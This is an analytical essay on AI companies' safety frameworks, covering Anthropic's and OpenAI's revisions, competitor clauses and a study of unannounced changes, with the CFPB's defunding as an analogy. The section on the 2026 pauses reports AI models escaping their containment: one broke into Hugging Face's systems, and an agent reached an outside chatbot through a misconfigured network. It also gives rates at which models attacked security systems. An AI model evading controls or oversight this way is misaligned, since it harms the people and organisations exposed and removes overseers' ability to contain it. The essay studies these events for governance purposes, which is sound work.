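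The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding arrangement in May 2024, but the bureau still needed a director willing to ask for the money. Trump fired the director on 1 February 2025 and soon made his new budget director, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting head. Vought told staff to stop work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money because it already had $711.6 million. In July 2025 Congress lowered the funding cap from 12% to 6.5%, which reduced that year's maximum from about $823 million to $446 million. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization, Funding Cuts, and Litigation* (2026) calls the reduction a durable constraint.

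The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) planned to dismiss about 88% of its workforce, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026). By August 2025 it had dropped 17 of the 34 enforcement cases under way in January, 16 of them in a way that bars it from refiling them.

The Trump administration's opponents did better in court on layoffs and money at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A federal judge barred the mass layoffs in March 2025. In June 2026, an appeals court stopped the administration from immediately carrying out a revised plan to cut about two-thirds of the staff (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). The following month, a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that freezes the layoffs until the Senate confirms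 a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Confirmation would end the freeze, although Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels* suggests that the nominee might reconsider the cuts.

The administration argued in late 2025 that the Federal Reserve was running at a loss and so had no earnings with which to pay the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). More than twenty attorneys general sued together that December. In September 2026 a federal court in Oregon held that Vought's refusal to request money was unlawful and unconstitutional, and that the current acting director, Mark Paoletta, must request what the bureau needs. This account comes from *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, one of the winning parties. Berry's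 *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026) confirms the ruling and notes that two other judges had decided similarly.

These victories preserved the bureau but little of its work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published the latest figures on 1 December 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* reports that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has started one new case since changing its priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. Almost 40% of its staff, 679 people, retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. The revised layoff plan would remove 1,152 posts, so voluntary departures achieved more than half of the planned reduction.

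The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the regulatory burden and stay within its legal authority. A new administration is entitled to change an agency's priorities, and low enforcement figures alone don't prove sabotage. But a change of priorities doesn't easily explain an attempt to remove nearly nine-tenths of the staff combined with a refusal to request money.

| Protection | Outcome | Reason |
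|---|---|---|
| Director removable only for cause | Failed | It did not cover a vacancy, and the Supreme Court struck it down |
| Money outside the annual budget | Partly held | Courts enforced it, but it relied on the director to ask, and Congress lowered the cap |
| Job security for staff | Partly held | Courts stopped mass layoffs but could not stop people from leaving |
| Powers and duties in statute | Held on paper | Leaders had wide discretion over how much to enforce |
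| Outside audit | Partly held | GAO published its findings but could not get all the information it wanted |

The courts were most useful when they could clearly determine whether a duty had been met, such as whether the director had requested money. They could not make the bureau examine a bank thoroughly. GAO could describe the decline but not reverse it, and the bureau made even describing it difficult. The bureau declined to meet GAO for GAO's first report, citing the litigation. For the second, it answered many questions but none about trends and priorities in its examinations. It also said it would pay less attention to companies over which states have "ample authority", but did not define the phrase or identify the companies.

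### Procedures that outlast their authors

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that lawmakers can use procedure to control an agency long after they leave office. Lawmakers can't foresee every decision, but they can require the agency to announce its proposals, accept comments, respond to evidence and wait before acting. These requirements give the program's beneficiaries warning while they can still object, and grounds to sue later. The beneficiaries still have an interest in the program after the lawmakers who created it have left.

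*Regulatory Pluralism* points out that the procedures work only if someone invokes them. At the consumer bureau, the staff union and the state attorneys general had lawyers, legal standing and a reason to do so. A rule requiring Larkfield to give notice before dropping a test would achieve little if the notice went only to the chief executive's appointees.

The political scientist Terry Moe explained in 1989 why so many agencies seem designed to fail. An agency's opponents usually have enough votes to influence its design, and they demand divided authority, extra reviews and other features that stop it from working well. Its supporters expect opponents to run the agency one day, so they also constrain it with detailed rules that make it clumsy even under friendly leadership.

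A framework can go through the same negotiation. Suppose Larkfield's product executives agree to sign only if a second committee must approve any halt and the testing budget is described as "reasonable". The extra committee makes a halt easier to delay, and the vague budget makes testing funds easier to cut, though both requests sound harmless. A drafter can check each concession against the list of disabling moves before accepting it.

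David Noll is similarly wary of adding new procedures to every agency, because they would also obstruct officials acting in good faith. He would rather design particular programs to be harder to sabotage, by setting who leads them, how many bodies share authority and how much discretion the law allows. The 2010 law shares authority by letting state attorneys general enforce its consumer protections, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the bureau.

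### Where the analogy breaks

Every measure that helped protect the bureau's staff or money relied on a statute and a court. A company framework has neither by default. No law guarantees Larkfield's testers a budget, and an outsider can't ordinarily sue the company just for testing less than it promised. Some states have begun to regulate frameworks, but the officials who enforce those laws may also dismiss the risks.

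A company's leader also has more authority over the rules than a bureau director does. A director who nullifies a law defies Congress, but a company's management usually writes its own framework and can amend it, so Larkfield's chief executive may be breaking a promise without exceeding their authority. Amending a framework is also much easier than repealing a government rule, which generally requires an agency to give public notice and reasons that will hold up in court. A company can publish a weaker version in an afternoon, which makes open abandonment more likely.

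*Seila Law* restricts Congress because the president has constitutional control of the executive branch, but no such doctrine stops a company from appointing a safety officer whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Company law sets other limits, but a founder could still decide in advance who fills a vacancy on the safety committee. The founder could also make funding for testing automatic, so that no successor can cut it off by not requesting it.

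## How AI companies have revised their own frameworks

AI companies are free to amend their frameworks, and most have done so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that seven of the twelve companies with a framework had published at least two labelled versions. Some changes corrected rules that had proved unworkable, while others removed constraints the company could have kept.

Most of the leaders who made these changes say they are concerned about the risks, so the revisions don't directly show how a framework would fare under a dismissive leader. They do show how much a company can remove from its framework while its leaders still say they believe in it, and a dismissive successor would inherit the framework with those parts already gone.

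### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than any other company. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public list of versions with notes on what changed.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets up the policy, with a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Makes testing rules more flexible and doubles the interval between evaluations |
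| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the one for automating AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Exempts more kinds of insider from a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the policy, drops the unilateral pause, and adds roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
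| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

METR's list also has a version 3.4.

With version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Its testers had replaced some of the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending it. Some evaluations left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the testers had not designed the evaluations to provide the safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

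Anthropic judged that all four problems posed minimal risk, and some of its remedies were better than others. It had no technique that could confidently predict the sixfold margin, so amending the policy to acknowledge this corrected an error. Anthropic responded to the weak elicitation by tracking the gaps systematically, which fixes the work without changing the rule. The new six-month interval is harder to defend. Anthropic explained that the three extra days had produced better evaluations and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. That justifies some slack, but a three-day overrun hardly justifies adding three months, during which a model could improve a great deal.

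Outsiders would probably never have noticed most of these lapses if Anthropic had not published them. A leader who thought the evaluations were pointless would have little reason to order such a review, let alone publish it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote to narrow the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft that the policy requires once a model reaches certain thresholds. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people who were both highly skilled and working under a state's influence. The new footnote excludes insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. The standard therefore no longer requires protection against a skilled engineer who plans to steal a model's weights for profit, with no government involved.

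Anthropic called this a minor revision. Defending against a company's own best engineers is extremely difficult, and under the old wording Anthropic may have promised more than any developer could deliver. But the amendment also made the standard easier to meet, and readers have to work through the footnote to see by how much.

### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

Anthropic originally committed to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, even if rivals carried on. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that commitment. The usual argument for dropping such a commitment is that a company that pauses alone lets less careful developers take the lead.

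After readers queried the new text, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it may introduce development pauses "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", even when the policy does not require them. Any company already has that freedom. A chief executive who kept scaling without adequate safeguards would have broken a commitment under the original wording, but would not violate the new wording by never deeming a pause appropriate.

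Anthropic had also been finding its thresholds harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. Writing these reports was sensible once the assessments no longer produced clear results. But the uncertainty does not explain why Anthropic needed to remove the duty to pause, since a company could pause on an uncertain result as well as on a clear one.

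Version 3.0 also began requiring Anthropic to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance, which gives employees more ways to raise possible violations, including informal inquiries. Version 3.2 then allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external review of the Risk Reports. The Trust's trustees are financially disinterested and can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

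Together, the 2026 revisions dropped a promise to stop and added ways for other people to learn what is happening. A chief executive who dismisses the risks would have more freedom to continue under version 3.2 than under 1.0, but would find it harder to keep the trustees uninformed. The power over reviewers matters most because management can no longer choose a friendly reviewer alone, though that power does not extend to stopping a release.

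Anthropic's list of versions includes redlines, which mark every edit, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the revision that removed the pause. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would be hard to read, but it was also the revision readers most needed help understanding.

### OpenAI's two versions and the promised third

OpenAI published the beta of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the framework limited the deployment or development of models based on their level of risk and set up a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI was to run evaluations at least every time a model's effective training compute doubled, and to test versions with and without safeguards. The commentator initially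 praised the plan, then mostly withdrew the praise and hoped that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, released in April 2025, put more emphasis on proving that safeguards work. OpenAI now writes a Safeguards Report alongside its report on a model's capabilities, and the advisory group reviews both before recommending whether to deploy. OpenAI says this gives more detail about how it designs strong safeguards and checks them. Separating the reports is useful because a reader can consider how dangerous the model is without first accepting OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards. But OpenAI's standard for release is that risks be "sufficiently minimized", and its leadership still decides what is sufficient.

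In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI adds that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the computing-power thresholds that bring a model under the law.

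Anthropic has a similar companion to its own policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu notes that Anthropic lists the changes but has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal where it publishes the framework, so readers can't check the list against the originals.

Keeping two documents lets a company experiment in a voluntary one while meeting its legal duties in the other. But a leader who dismisses the risks could then carefully maintain the legal document and let the voluntary one lapse, along with the practices that went beyond the law.

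On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite of a document that mostly dated back to 2023, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used milder wording, pledging to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment and to better reflect what future models can do.

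OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, but it has described its new practices elsewhere. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). OpenAI was then still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

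For now, OpenAI's practice seems to be stricter than its framework in several respects. That is much better than the reverse, but the additional protections are less secure than those in the framework, because a new chief executive could end a practice described in a company article without amending the framework.

Comparing versions of a framework also does not reveal changes in the organisation that applies it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

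### The pauses of 2026

The same summer produced the best evidence so far that a framework can accompany costly action, though it began with a failure. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, an unreleased OpenAI research model evaded the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what it could do. A company can fail this way by misjudging one model, even if nobody there dismisses the risks in general.

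OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then let them resume case by case under new controls. On 7 August it separately reported that another model, Astra, had performed well enough in evaluations that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level covers any model that can exploit unknown flaws unaided, or that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

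Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required. The company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was holding back its largest planned run. It had also made monitoring compulsory when its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. The monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. The most serious alerts go straight to safety, security and research staff, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI acknowledged that meeting the new security standards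 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

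In a second escape, on 20 September, a research agent exploited a badly configured part of OpenAI's network to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers.

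The framework probably helped to shape OpenAI's response to Astra, although the evidence can't separate its effect from that of a recent breach or of the leaders' own concern. The slowdown of Astra fits the framework closely. Version 2 requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and OpenAI acted when it could not rule that level out, without waiting for proof. Larkfield's successor insisted on proof in a similar position and released the model. But the breach had embarrassed OpenAI and given it strong reasons to tighten security whatever the framework required. OpenAI linked the two-week pause mainly to the breach, and the September pause followed an escape, not a test result.

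No one outside the company decided when the safeguards were good enough. A leader who dismissed the risks could have called the same evaluations inconclusive, or declared the safeguards sufficient on 8 August.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other companies have left a shorter record of revisions. Zhu found four labelled versions of Google DeepMind's framework and two of Meta's. The Future of Life Institute reported that both companies have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, so Anthropic is not the only company to have retreated from that promise.

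xAI has published five versions and no account of any of its four revisions. A reader who wants to know what changed has to compare the texts line by line. This is still possible, because the versions have different labels. Across the twelve companies, Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a file with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two people could then download documents with the same name and hold different promises.

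### How much change goes unannounced

*Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, measures how fully companies' own accounts of their framework revisions describe the changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework texts and 9 companion documents, along with every changelog, redline and announcement issued with a revision. The study traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

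A commitment is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A plain present-tense statement, such as "we test every model", counts as the strongest kind. A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what happens as a result. For example, changing "we test every model" to "we may test every model" would weaken the obligation, and changing it to "we test every major model" would narrow the scope.

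Zhu then classifies each change by what someone who read only the company's account would learn. A change is announced if that person would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account does not identify the commitment even as part of a group. For example, Anthropic's note on version 3.3 partly announces a change to the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Someone who read the note without the redline would learn that the threshold now tracks "the threat model of concern" better, but not whether it became easier or harder to reach.

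From these counts Zhu calculates two rates for each pair of versions:

- strict silent revision rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient silent revision rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

The comparison of Anthropic's versions 3.0 and 3.1 covers 61 commitments and five material changes. Anthropic published a redline that marks all five changes, so the strict and lenient rates are both zero. To see how much a reader depends on the redline, Zhu also assessed the changes using only the version history and changelog. Without the redline, three changes were announced, one was partly announced and one was silent. The strict rate counts both the partly announced change and the silent one, giving 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The lenient rate counts only the silent change, giving 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

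Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor clarifications plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Its description and Zhu's can both be fair, because Anthropic was judging whether the policy as a whole had changed significantly, while Zhu counts any commitment that now binds the company differently. Readers can check the changes themselves in the redline.

The overall rates are higher, with 64% of material changes silent under the strict standard (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% under the lenient standard. Companies therefore announced about 36% of material changes fully and another 34% in part. Itemised changelogs and narrative announcements differed by only eight percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance with eight pairs. The number of separate items a company listed mattered more, which is why Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list their changes.

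Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. Specialisation may prevent the people writing the changelog from seeing everything their colleagues changed, but that would hide strengthenings and weakenings equally. Or organisations may display one thing and do another, which would make unfavourable changes less visible. The results fit the second explanation better, although this could happen without anyone intending to deceive, because people who write announcements tend to lead with what is new and attractive.

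Some of the figures depend on Zhu's coding rules. Zhu coded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the three-quarters figure. Dividing one commitment into three can also raise the silent rate, because companies often describe changes in groups. Zhu recalculated the rates by section of the framework to check how much this mattered.

The reliability of the coding is a greater concern, because no person other than Zhu coded the commitments independently. Anthropic's Claude did the first pass, on documents that included Anthropic's own. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 results and changed 56 decisions about whether a company had announced a change. Zhu reclassified 46 of these from silent to partly announced, which lowers the lenient rate but does not change the strict rate. Zhu spot-checked 45 of the other 466 results, made one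 correction, and accepted the rest.

Three further runs of the same model agreed closely about which changes were material, scoring 0.92 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.76 to 0.80 on the harder question of whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. This shows that the model applies the rules consistently, but it could be making the same mistake every time. The finding that companies leave many changes unannounced is probably correct, given how large it is, but the exact percentages are less certain.

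A low silent rate would also offer little reassurance under a leader who dismisses the risks. Larkfield weakened its framework in practice without changing the text, so it had no silent revisions to count. Zhu's measure can detect when a company quietly weakens its promises, but not when it ignores them.

### Precedents for a dismissive successor

Suppose that in the second year Larkfield's chief executive decides to amend the text after all. Larkfield could double the interval between tests to avoid rushed work, exclude its own engineers from the threats a security standard covers because no company can fully guard against them, and replace its promise to hold back a model with a statement that it may do so. Each change would have a precedent at a company known for its concern about safety, and Larkfield could repeat that company's reasons without believing them.

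A stated reason is therefore weak evidence that a change is a correction. A better test is to take a case in which the old rule would have forced the company to act and ask what the new rule would require. The change to Anthropic's sixfold margin passes this test reasonably well, because testers could not have measured the margin reliably and the old rule would have forced little except guesswork. Removing the mandatory pause fails the test, because version 1.0 required Anthropic to stop scaling if safeguards fell behind, while version 3.1 only allows it to pause. That change was a retreat, even if Anthropic was right to think the old promise unwise.

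OpenAI's rewritten framework will constrain future leaders more than the version it replaces if it keeps the requirement for safeguards during development, under which OpenAI slowed Astra, and adds the monitoring and stage reviews that OpenAI already practises. If it instead leaves the timing of safeguards to management's judgement, OpenAI could comply fully in a similar case without slowing down.

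## Deciding what to promise when rivals promise less

A promise to stop when safeguards fall behind puts a company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals make no such promise. A framework's designer can include it anyway and risk that a later leader drops it under pressure, or can include a weaker promise that the company will probably keep. Anthropic made the strong promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy.

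### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody wants to hold back alone. Combined with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, the argument runs as follows:

1. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company can't make the world safe by making its own models safe.
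2. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research.
4. No company can achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies.
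5. Governments are unlikely to impose safeguards on everyone soon, because they have turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic concludes that it should not commit unconditionally to stopping. It now separates the measures it will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second depends on how close the rivals are, since a company a year ahead can pause for two months and still be in front. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The third premise matters most here, because it assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than its rivals. A successor who dismissed the risks would make that assumption false but would still have the freedom that the argument had justified.

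Another argument for giving up the pause applies even if the company isn't careful. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A leader who dismisses the risks would have the same incentive and fewer scruples about acting on it. But that is also a reason to let someone else make the declaration, which wouldn't require giving up the pause.

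### What the critics and defenders said

Many people understood the old promise as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuking a critic who had said the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. His colleague Drake Thomas thinks the new policy is better but concedes that many employees, including him, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which he calls poor judgement.

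The text was always more flexible than that. In version 1.0, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" to a framework that would "evolve over time". From October 2024, the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, but since version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

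Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but argues that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. This matters especially for the new policy, because its promise to match careful rivals influences them only if they believe it. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adding the reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

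Mowshowitz also objects that "you should see the other guy" could become an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk. A leader who dismisses the risks could use this excuse without lying, since nearly every developer can point to a rival that is arguably worse.

The defenders answer that the alternatives were poor. Williams and Freund consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and relied on the escape clause, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They prefer the last because relying on the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to understate its own contribution to the risk. Even Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable, though he thinks Anthropic should still answer for breaking the promise.

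Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expects that a company pausing alone in the current political climate would look deluded and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He also doubts that anyone can specify in advance when such a pause would be wise. He thinks a framework should not aim to improve a company where nobody values safety, because the science is too immature to support rules detailed enough to do that. In his view, frameworks work mainly through employees who take them seriously.

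Karnofsky is probably right about technical rules, such as which safeguards a future model will need. But requiring a company to publish its test results by a certain date doesn't take an advanced science of risk. His objection is therefore compatible with a modest set of duties that bind even a leader who dismisses the risks.

A strong promise can also be useful when a company abandons it, because the change can warn outsiders. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments, so outsiders learned of the change before any dangerous release. A successor who dismisses the risks and inherits the new policy would have no such promise to abandon, so outsiders would not get the same warning.

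### Clauses that depend on competitors

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. It usually relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a second one may seem to add little. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen frameworks used or implied this comparison.

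In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

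OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, and Williams and colleagues explain why this judgment is difficult. A company has to establish what the rival's model can do, but Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. It must then assess safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Finally, it has to show that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The case for weakening safeguards is weaker still for models that might escape human control. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the total to almost 2%.

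A chief executive who dismisses the risks could treat a rival's boastful press release as proof of its capabilities, and the rival's silence about safeguards as proof that it has none. The executive would also readily judge that weakening their own company's safeguards adds no risk. But whatever the executive believes, the company must still announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

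Requiring a company to remain more protective than its rival also limits how far companies can push one another to weaken their safeguards. Suppose two companies have this clause and their safeguards score 10 and 6. The first may drop to 7, but the second can't respond by dropping to 5, because it is already less protective than the first. If a third company without the clause scores 2, however, both can drop to 3. The least careful developer then sets the standard, which is the outcome Anthropic's argument was meant to avoid.

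Meta's 2025 framework counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". A leader at Meta who dismissed the risks could point to a comparable model elsewhere and conclude that Meta's had never reached the critical threshold, without invoking a clause or announcing anything.

Anthropic's commitments work the opposite way, adding duties when rivals behave well or are far behind. Appendix A of its policy describes three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

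| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
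| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic decides whether each scenario applies, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure. A dismissive leader could escape the first duty by citing a rival's claim that it was about to catch up. The second duty lapses if even one relevant competitor is careless or secretive. The leader could avoid the third by arguing that the safeguard would be more expensive for Anthropic. Even if Anthropic tried to match the safeguard and failed, it would not have to delay anything.

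These clauses also differ in what happens when a company can't find out what a rival is doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic's duties under Appendix A don't arise, which gives a leader who wants to proceed under Anthropic's policy a reason not to ask.

Anthropic restricts the use of marginal risk arguments. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a check on a leader who accepts that AI is dangerous but blames competitors. But it applies only when Anthropic has determined that the risk across the industry is high, and a dismissive leader would not make that determination.

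### When a conditional promise works

Suppose Larkfield and a rival, Marlow, must each decide whether to hold back a risky model until safeguards are ready. If only one company releases early, it gains 4 points and the other loses 4. If both release early, each gains 1 from earlier sales. Each early release also does some expected harm to everyone, which Larkfield's founder puts at 3 points and the dismissive successor at zero.

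| Outcome | Founder's score | Successor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only Larkfield proceeds | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| Only Marlow proceeds | −4 − 3 = −7 | −4 |
| Both proceed | 1 − 6 = −5 | 1 |

Without any promise, even the founder does better by proceeding, whatever Marlow does. If Marlow's leader thinks the same way, both companies proceed and score −5, though both would have preferred to hold back and score 0. If Larkfield alone promises unconditionally to hold back and Marlow proceeds, the founder scores −7.

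Now suppose each company promises to hold back as long as the other does, and each can see what the other is doing. Larkfield can no longer expect to proceed alone, because Marlow would follow. The founder has to choose between 0 for holding back and −5 for proceeding, and holds back.

The successor gets a payoff of 0 from holding back and 1 from proceeding, so it proceeds. Better verification wouldn't help, because the successor sees no harm for the agreement to prevent. Proceeding also releases Marlow from its promise, so one dismissive leader ends the restraint at both companies. Only a veto or a penalty larger than the gain would change the successor's decision.

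The promise can fail because of poor information even when both leaders are willing to hold back. Suppose each company holds back only if it has strong evidence that the other is doing so, as in Appendix A, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting that evidence. The four outcomes are then equally likely, so the founder's average score is (0 + 1 − 7 − 5) ÷ 4 = −2.75.

If each company instead holds back unless it has strong evidence that the other is proceeding, two willing companies both hold back and score 0, provided neither gets false evidence. This rule does worse if Marlow always proceeds. Larkfield would notice only half the time and average −6, whereas under the first rule it would always proceed and score −5. The second rule therefore gains 2.75 points against a willing rival and loses 1 against an unwilling one. With these invented numbers, it is better if there is at least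 a 27% chance that Marlow is willing.

### The proposals for shared limits

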